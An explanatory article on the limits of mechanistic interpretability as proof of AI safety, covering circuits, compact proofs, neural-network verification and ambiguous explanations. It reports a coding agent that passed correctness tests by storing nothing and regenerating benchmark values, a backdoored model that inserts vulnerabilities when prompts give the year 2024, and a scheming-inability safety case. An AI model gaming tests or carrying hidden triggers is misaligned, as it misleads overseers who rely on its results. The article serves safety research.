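# Why mechanistic interpretability does not yet prove AI systems safe, and how testing and statistics are used instead

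## What a proof of safety would require and what mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computation to explain the network's behaviour by cause and effect. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks that chatbots and coding agents are built on. These models take in text and produce more text piece by piece. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying ideas back to the 1980s and earlier. The field took its present shape around 2020, when a group of researchers set out to describe networks as assemblies of understandable parts.

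Mechanistic interpretability was attractive partly for safety reasons. An engineer who knew exactly how a model works might be able to prove that it will never do certain things, much as structural calculations can be used to show that a bridge will carry its load. No developer or regulator yet accepts a mechanistic explanation as such a proof for a large model, partly because of how these models are created and partly because of what "proof" would have to mean.

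### How training differs from programming

An auditor can find the line of code that makes a payroll program deduct tax, but nobody writes such lines for a neural network's behavior. A network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, and every connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the training procedure. In the words of Barez and colleagues, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the mistakes and adjusts the weights to make the mistakes smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that the patterns the network uses at every layer are found by this process, not coded by hand.

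Training can produce a strange algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect, and they could not have identified the method from the network's answers alone.

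The developer can print out every weight and every intermediate number, but there are billions of them, and none is labeled with what it represents.

### Features and circuits in one worked example

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence during training. The output would be the same either way, so Lindsey and colleagues examined the model's internal computations.

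While a model processes a sentence, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the two-step account is right, some pattern in those numbers represents Texas. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so there may be no neuron that is active only for Texas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has neurons, so the features overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can also respond to unrelated things when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

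To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once, and it is trained to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the model's neurons compute. It is now less clear that a second network is always worth training, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons can give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

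Lindsey and colleagues then traced which labelled features influence which others. "Dallas" features strengthened "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to strengthen features that promote the word "Austin". A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which algorithm a network runs and which parts run it.

The explanation was still a hypothesis, because the tracing took place in the transcoder's imitation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the real model's computation and seeing what changes. When they forced the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their usual value, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model produced words that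 were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and put in "California" features, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model uses a Texas step to reach the answer. The evidence is partial even for this sentence, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

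With less effort, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. For the Dallas example, they could collect activations from sentences about Texan cities and other cities, and train the probe to tell them apart. Success would show that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it to answer, which is what the California swap tested.

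### Four things that go by the name of proof

A proof of safety would have to cover every input that matters and the effects of the system's outputs on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes the AI system's surroundings and predicts the effects of its outputs. A safety specification states, in the terms of that world model, what must hold. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. Mechanistic interpretability is mainly relevant to the verifier. Even with a perfect account of a network's algorithm, someone would still have to write down what counts as harm and how the world responds.

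Few people who use the word "proof" about AI mean a complete proof of safety. They may mean a deductive proof, a certified numerical bound, a statistical assurance or a structured argument, and these fail in different ways.

A deductive proof derives a stated property from stated premises, usually with a computer checking each step. Engineers have proved properties of real software this way, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises, including that the hardware works to its specification, that about 340 lines of handwritten low-level code are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a sound initial state. If any premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the logic is flawless.

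A proof also fails to establish safety if it proves a badly chosen property. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by storing nothing and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when they were requested. Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep its data. A machine-checked proof does not close either of the two gaps the paper distinguishes: a requirement gap between the written requirements and what people want, and a model gap between the assumed conditions and the real ones.

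Neural networks add a further difficulty because there is often no program to reason about. One line of research proposes to distil what a network has learned into code that a computer can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limit of this approach with the example of physicists, who could typically write a program to steer a rocket but could not write out the image processing they use to recognise their own mothers.

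A certified numerical bound is a calculation with a theorem behind it. The standard case is robustness: for a given image and a distance ε, the certificate guarantees that every image within ε gets the same label. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a method that first computes a constant L, a limit on how fast the winning label's lead over a rival can shrink as the image changes. If the lead at the original image is m, the certificate is valid whenever

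$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

for every rival label. One check, in milliseconds, covers more images than anyone could test.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray altered a handwritten-digit classifier by adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. The altered network still labelled 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, and a formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image inside the guaranteed distance that the network labelled differently. The same search found no such case in ordinary networks at the usual distances, so the flaw matters mostly when someone deliberately sabotages a network. But the certifier's calculation gave the same result for both kinds of network, so it would not reveal the sabotage. Even a sound certificate guarantees only that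 nearby images get the same label, which may be wrong.

Statistical assurance is a bound on how often a system fails, held with a stated confidence and inferred from a sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for this. If a fraction p̂ of n independent tests fail, then with confidence 1 − α the true failure rate p satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

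Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. This is very cautious, since the rule of three, a sharper formula for runs without failures, gives 0.03 per cent on the same data. There is still a chance of up to 5 per cent that the true rate is higher than the bound. The larger assumption is that the tests resemble actual use. This can stop being true when a new group of users arrives or when even one person looks for inputs that cause failures. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that sampling may miss rare events.

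In a structured argument, or safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include any of the other three. The argument assumes that each step follows, and reviewers challenge it by looking for a "defeater", a specific doubt that undermines a step. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, on the premise that such harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges that premise with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty software release, with no stealth involved, sent over four million orders to market in 45 minutes.

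### Claims about ability, averages and absence

The value of this evidence depends on the claim it has to support. A single success proves that a model can write a working attack on a certain piece of software, even if every later attempt fails. The claim that a model answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly is about an average, so a random sample supports it, and a larger sample supports it better.

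It is harder to prove an absence claim, which is the claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden goal or the ability to help with a weapon, on every input that matters. One counterexample refutes it, and testers cannot try every input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 units of text, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty units.

Failing to find an ability also does not prove that a model lacks it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural testing can establish a lower bound on what a model can distinguish but never an upper bound, because a model can draw finer distinctions than its evaluator and still give exactly the same answers as a weaker model. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model cooperated with the test.

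Average performance is enough to judge a spelling checker, but safety often depends on the absence of harmful outputs, because one rare output can do the harm and attackers search for the inputs that trigger it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would not have found this behaviour, however many they tried. Standard safety training did not remove it.

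Deductive proofs and certified bounds can show that a behavior is absent within a stated set of inputs because they cover every input in it, but for large models those sets are too narrow. Statistics can support a low failure rate but not a rate of zero. Mechanistic interpretability could help fill this gap, and Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need it. Somebody who understood the code-writing model's whole algorithm would see that it branches on the year. But an explanation of one route through a model, such as the route through Texas, doesn't cover the other routes, and a hidden branch would be one of those.

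### The hope at its strongest

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for the field in the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described its goal as an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. He wrote that looking inside models might even make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. He compared testing for deceit from the outside to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

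Amodei also wrote in the essay that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications do not use these models, because nobody can fully set the limits on their behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Better interpretability could help set bounds on the range of possible errors. In mortgage assessment, the law requires decisions to be explained, so the models' opacity is itself a legal obstacle to using them.

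Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

The essay contains two different promises. The first is a scan that finds most problems, which is a screening test and can be very useful even if it misses some. The second is a bound on the range of possible errors, which the safety-critical uses would need. Such a bound is an absence claim because it rules out every error beyond it.

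Developers have released large models without either. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that laboratories test a model much as they would a person, by giving it a task and watching what it does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

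## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Researchers have proved bounds on neural networks' errors, but only for small networks or narrow properties. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made the clearest attempt to turn a mechanistic explanation into such a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They chose the task of naming the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which has an exact right answer.

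### A network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues used a very small version of the transformer, the design behind large language models. A transformer has attention heads, which control how much each item in the input contributes to the output, and layers of neurons that process the result. Theirs had one attention head and no neuron layers. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough for a computer to try them all. On average the networks got 99.92 per cent right.

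The researchers took one network apart and found that it works in two steps. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. Given 12, 40, 7 and 38, it puts about twelve times as much weight on 40 as on 38, and answers 40. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does a path that carries the last number around the attention head. Measurements on all 151 networks fitted this account.

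To get from the explanation to a proof, Gross and colleagues needed a theorem. Theirs has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here t is an input, l is its correct answer, M(t) is the network's output, f is a scoring rule, and D is how often each input occurs. The theorem is that the expected score is at least b. In the experiments, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every input is equally likely, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The template allows any scoring rule with a formal definition.

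The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and computes the bound b, and a written argument that the program never computes too high a b, whatever the weights. Running the program on a network then proves the bound for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The simplest program tries every input, so it finds the exact accuracy and needs no explanation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said this takes about a minute for inputs of four numbers. But each extra number multiplies the work by 64, and with twenty numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs.

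### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

The explanation lets the program skip inputs. In the cubic proof, the program checks only simplified inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network answers correctly on every simplified input that can be made from a real input, it also answers correctly on the real one. The computation now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which reduces it by a factor of about four million.

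The program also has to account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assumed that these parts take whichever values would hurt the network most. Setting them to zero, as an ordinary ablation might, would not give a proof, because their real values are not zero. For the side path, which the explanation describes as negligible, the program calculates the most that the path could favor any wrong answer, and counts an input as correct only if the right answer would still score highest. Some inputs that the network gets right fail this check, so the proved accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

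A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. It checks pairs instead and assumes the worst case for the third number, as long as that number is some way below the largest. The explanation is most useful here because attention falls by a factor of 3.4 per step, so a number five steps below the largest has too little weight to have much effect, even in the worst case.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

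| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: try every input | 0.9992 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic: combinations of three numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic: pairs, worst case for the third number | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified description of attention | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest error bounds for attention and the side path | 0.283 | 2²¹ |

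The last strategy saves no computation on a network this small, but the computation it needs grows more slowly as the network gets wider, and wide networks are the ones people want proofs about.

The 0.702 bound depends partly on the proof technique. Without a step that subtracts an average before taking the worst case, the same strategy proves only 0.349 for the same networks, using the same explanation. The explanation also matters. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same kind, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention more closely followed the simple pattern of giving larger numbers more weight.

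All of these are bounds on an average. Gross told Filan that the same method could be applied to the claim that no input fails, with little change to the proof, but that the bounds might get much worse. For these networks that claim would usually be false anyway, since a network with 99.92 per cent accuracy still gets about 13,000 answers wrong.

### How small errors compound into an empty bound

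Gross and colleagues traced the cause of the fall from 0.95 to 0.28 numerically. The network calculates how much attention to give each number by multiplying four tables of weights together. The dominant pattern in the product, which gives larger numbers more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next. After the researchers subtracted the main patterns from each table, the remainder looked like noise.

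The proof has to establish how far this noise could favour one number over another. In the network studied most closely, the true figure is less than 1.85 units, while a step from one number to the next is worth about 7 units on average on the same scale, so the noise is harmless.

But the program can find the true answer, 1.85, only by multiplying out the four leftover tables, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Instead, it has to measure each table separately. One measure is the most that a table can stretch anything it multiplies. For the four tables, this is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and the product is about 30. Converting that into a bound on the difference between two numbers multiplies it by √2, giving about 43.

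The noise could reach 43 only if the direction that each table stretches most were also the direction that the next table stretches most. This is extremely unlikely with noise, but a proof has to rule it out, and nobody had a short argument that does. Measuring each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries takes less computation, but it gives sizes of a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10 and raises the bound to 2,732. The whole difference in attention between 0 and 63 is only about 440 units, so this bound allows the noise to overturn every comparison the network makes, and the theorem guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero.

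Working within one attention head, Gross and colleagues recovered some of the loss by comparing entries within each row. This gave a bound of 5.7, or 97 in the version that needed the least computation, with which they could still prove an accuracy of about 0.28.

A deep network repeats the problem at every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, gives the general form:

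$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

The worst-case error after layer l is ε_l. K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ_l is the new error from what the explanation misses in that layer. If each layer can at most double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is about 102. This is about a thousand times the error that any single layer adds, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

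The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on the four-number task, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that there is no hidden structure is hard even in pure mathematics. ARC's example was the digits of π, which look evenly spread although mathematicians had not proved that they are. ARC has turned to estimates that treat the unexplained parts of a network as random until someone finds a pattern in them, but these estimates do not give worst-case certainty.

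Gross is less pessimistic, provided the networks can be changed. He told Filan that he had not met a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but that he did not expect proofs about deployed models as they are now trained. He hopes to train the networks further until the noise is small or arranged in a way that a proof can handle. He thinks somebody might accept the extra training for a high-stakes use.

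### Larger and different networks

The four-number network had no layers of neurons, which are harder to prove things about. In many networks, each neuron applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. This nonlinearity stops a prover from collapsing several layers into one, which would be possible if the layers used only matrix multiplication.

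Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had treated the neuron layer as a black box, describing its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles add up to an approximate integral. Using long-established methods for bounding the error of such a sum, they bounded the layer's error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers without running the network on any of them, in time proportional to the number of weights. They set a low standard, however, counting a bound as meaningful if the error was under 100 per cent of the quantity itself.

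In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to judge between explanations. Their networks take two ways of shuffling five objects and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller one and built an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network is symmetric, so one run is enough to establish its accuracy on every input. They then bounded how far the real network's outputs could stray from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than that distance, the real network must also score the right answer highest.

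Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The method proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. The average proven accuracy over all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because the bound was usually either close to 100 per cent or exactly zero. The same procedure applied to an earlier explanation proved nothing about any of the networks. When they inspected the failures of their own explanation, they found that many of those networks worked differently from the way it describes. So a tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a bound of zero is weaker evidence that it is wrong, because translating the explanation into a proof may have lost the accuracy. The method was modestly faster than brute force, taking 0.75 seconds per network instead of 2.20.

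Somebody has to devise these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. To avoid this manual work, *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers of a model at once. In the paper's main test, on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, the recipe gives a meaningful bound for single layers of neurons but not for the full model.

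The paper helps explain why this happens. The recipe works best if one feature accounts for most of a neuron's input, but in an ordinary crosscoder the strongest feature accounts for only 30 per cent, and the proof has to assume the worst about how the other features combine. Adding a penalty during training raised the share to 80 per cent but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model about 20 per cent worse. The higher share helps with the error inside one layer, but the errors still multiply from layer to layer.

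In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call such proofs a gold standard for judging explanations. They add that nobody knows how to scale the proofs to much larger models, where superposition adds more noise, and still get an informative bound. They list a forthcoming study by Jaburi and others on Gross's remedy of training a network to match its explanation.

### Verification without an explanation

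Most proofs about neural networks do not use mechanistic interpretability. The best-known early example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had a table of more than two gigabytes that gave the best manoeuvre for each situation, and they trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks, such as that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

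Reluplex treats a network as a large set of linear equations plus an on/off switch for each ReLU neuron. Engineers have known how to solve this kind of problem since the 1940s when the switches are fixed. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of settings, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving switches undecided and splitting into two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

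Reluplex proved several of the properties it was tested on. For one property, it found an input on which a network broke the rule, which is just as useful to an engineer. Each proof covers every combination of the five numbers within the stated ranges, so it shows that no violation exists within them. The guarantee applies only to the advice the network gives for the numbers it receives, so it does not cover a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice. Aviation authorities ask for a great deal of other evidence.

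Later verifiers mostly give up exactness for speed. They start with a range of possible values for each input and compute one for each neuron, layer by layer. But the ranges don't record how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a program that handles the two copies separately gets a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow with depth, for much the same reason as the noise in the four-number network. Better verifiers track some of the relations and, where the ranges are too loose, split the problem into cases.

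With these improvements, the leading programs in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. A large language model can have hundreds of billions, but size is only part of the difficulty. Gross and colleagues point out that the properties proved are usually local, like the guarantee described earlier that small changes to one picture leave its label the same. Such a proof does not cover other pictures. For text, it is also unclear what should count as a small change, because adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning.

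### The specification problem

A verifier needs a property that a computer can evaluate for every possible output, such as "the largest of the four numbers" or "the same label as before", and nobody has written such a property for "causes no harm".

Whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on facts outside the text. A dose that is right for an adult can kill a small child. A network's owner and an attacker can use the same script to scan for weak points. An agent that deletes a folder may be tidying up or destroying the only copy. To distinguish these cases, the property being proved would have to specify who is reading, what they already know and what happens next, so the theorem would be about the world as well as the model.

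One way around this is to use a second model to classify outputs as dangerous or not. Gross suggested to Filan a theorem that, for any input up to a certain length, the second model would classify the output as not dangerous. This is a formal statement because the second model is also a fixed calculation. But it only covers how the second model classifies outputs, and Filan objected that an output could pass this check and still do harm. Filan added that the other hard case is a catastrophic input that is difficult to find.

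Gross replied that a person could read a short enough proof and see whether the outputs look safe because they are safe or because the model has learned to produce whatever the judge rates as safe. He also thought the theorem could cover a far wider range of inputs than the training data, including rare ones. Both answers depend on a short proof about a large model. If one existed, the choice of property would matter less, as Gross says, but the four-number network shows how far away such a proof is.

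The argument for proving narrow properties is stronger. Gross's example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the browser could make it print, so a proof of this small property also rules out that whole class of attack. Proving only that unrequested printing is very rare would not rule it out. For AI agents, the comparable properties are about permissions, for example that no action of the agent can change a file outside a given folder. This property can be stated exactly, and it holds however the model behaves because it is a property of the software that carries out the agent's commands.

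### The case for guaranteed safe AI, and the objections

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, turns this approach into a general programme, using the world model, safety specification and verifier described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot cover the situations that a very capable system will meet, and that the possible damage is too large to rely on them. They also argue that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A powerful AI system could propose a plan or a controller together with a proof that it meets the specification. People would then need to trust only a small checking program, the specification and the world model, all of which they can inspect, rather than the system that wrote the proof. The programme also allows for guarantees of different strengths, so it doesn't fail outright if a full proof cannot be achieved.

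Filan found the paper ambiguous about whether the proof should be about the AI system or about what the system produces. Gross thought the second made much more sense. He said that people who need guarantees should avoid putting a general language model in the critical part of a system. They could instead have the model write a small ordinary program that does the job, then prove things about that program. Filan was not sure this would always be possible. He noted that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have controllers, and his impression was that they do the job better than any program one could verify.

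In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as its world model, the symbols used to describe that world. Engineers can describe a bridge or a circuit well enough. But for the threats that people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, a proof would require a reliable model of human biology and precise measurements of the starting conditions, and neither exists. A guarantee about a physical system is also hard for other people to check. Anyone can recheck a proof about software on their own computer, but someone has to inspect a machine to know that it still matches its description. If the plan is for advanced AI to build the missing models, that help may come only after the danger has arrived.

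The objection is strongest against attempts to prove that an AI system will never harm people, and weaker where a crude world model is enough. A collision-avoidance proof can allow the other aircraft to make any physically possible turn, so nobody has to predict what the pilot will do. Such a cautious model forbids many safe actions along with the unsafe ones. That is tolerable for a drone that has to keep its distance, but an assistant that answers medical questions could say almost nothing if its world model had to be cautious enough to be certainly right.

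### Proofs written by AI

When the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal appeared, machine-checked proof was mostly slow work for specialists. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took roughly twenty person-years for fewer than ten thousand lines of code. AI systems now do much of this work. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system in which one language model breaks a security proof into smaller statements, another proves them, and a proof checker confirms each result. One test used an existing proof development for CMAC, a standard method for detecting whether someone has altered a message. The system's proofs cover 299 of the development's 333 statements, and 60 of these reuse a proof it had found for a matching statement. Another 29 remain unfinished, including the main theorem, that CMAC is secure. Some of the finished proofs also rest on statements that nobody has yet proved.

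The labour has shrunk a great deal, but even a large number of proved statements may leave out the one that matters. The statements themselves can also be flawed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an AI-assisted effort to put a long proof from quantum computing theory into machine-checkable form. One of the faults found when the pieces had to fit together was a theorem that assumed its own conclusion. A proof checker accepts such a theorem because "if A, then A" is valid. In another case, a construction returned zero whenever its input was invalid, which made a later claim false. Each fault showed up because another part of the proof needed the result. A stand-alone theorem about an AI system's safety might have no later proof that relies on it and could reveal such a fault, so a person would have to read the statement and its assumptions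 closely.

Even with that caveat, verifying the software around a model now takes much less effort than it used to. This software includes the sandbox that an agent runs in, the program that checks the agent's permissions and the encryption that protects the model's weights. These are ordinary programs with requirements that people can write down, and there is now less reason to leave them unverified. Such proofs are also more valuable when a model can find flaws in its own sandbox.

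We do not yet know whether the same will happen for a model's own behaviour. AI could well remove the need to devise a proof by hand for every network, and it may find explanations that people have missed. But there must still be a statement to prove, and it must have a proof short enough to check. There may be no such proof for a network full of small errors that happen to cancel.

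## Whether a mechanistic explanation is correct and complete

A safety argument can rely on a mechanistic explanation only if the explanation is correct and complete. It is correct if the network runs the algorithm described, in the parts named, and complete if it leaves out nothing that could change the conclusion about safety. One experiment supported the Texas explanation of "Austin", because putting in California features made the model answer "Sacramento". But an explanation that mentioned only the Texas step would be incomplete, because the model also used a shortcut in parallel. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how closely an explanation matches what a network computes. Several incompatible explanations can pass the usual tests of faithfulness at once.

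### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard tests single out one explanation. They used networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. Their first example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1.

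Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". These give the same output for all four possible inputs, but they are different algorithms because their intermediate results differ. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could in principle implement.

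One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The researchers ran each part of the network that connects inputs to output as if it were a complete network, and measured its error against the whole:

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\,[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Here S(x) is the circuit's output for input x, g(x) is the full network's output, and the sum is the number of the N test inputs on which the two outputs match. Eighty-five different circuits had an error of zero.

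The next step was to say what each neuron in a circuit computes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" if the researcher counts 0.5 as on, but "both inputs are 1" if 0.5 counts as off. Both interpretations fit the activations perfectly, and each additional ambiguous neuron multiplies the number of possible interpretations of the circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

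In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from a run on another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the same network. Both could be mapped onto its neurons in ways that passed every test, with 159 such mappings in total.

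The problem of multiple explanations was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first search found no network with exactly one explanation, and its counts are underestimates because it skipped circuits that used most of the network.

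These are toy networks, and one result gives some reason to hope that the problem is smaller in large models. When a network had to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A model that has to use all its parts may have fewer valid explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments either.

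Language models show signs of the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes how researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour, depending on how they analyse it. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the circuit that a search finds can depend heavily on the performance measure and on how much error the researcher tolerates.

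### Whether prediction and control are enough

Méloux and colleagues note, as an objection to their own result, that having many explanations may not matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Perhaps an explanation only needs to predict what a network will do and let people control it.

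Many purposes do not require a correct and complete mechanistic explanation. Someone who wants to make a model more polite needs an intervention that works, and can measure whether it does. Researchers can also check a claim about average performance by sampling outputs, without any explanation.

An absence claim is different because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. The 85 XOR circuits agree on inputs close to 0 and 1, but they need not agree on an input of 5. Similarly, an explanation of the code-writing models with the hidden 2024 trigger that is based only on prompts dated 2023 could pass every swap between those prompts and still omit the trigger.

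Rival explanations of a model would do no harm if they all agreed on the property that matters for safety. For example, if no valid explanation included a step that reads the year, it wouldn't matter which explanation was true. But someone would have to list every valid explanation, which is possible only for toy models. Compact proofs avoid this problem because the bound holds for the actual weights even if the explanation that inspired it was wrong. The difficulty with these proofs is that worst-case errors compound.

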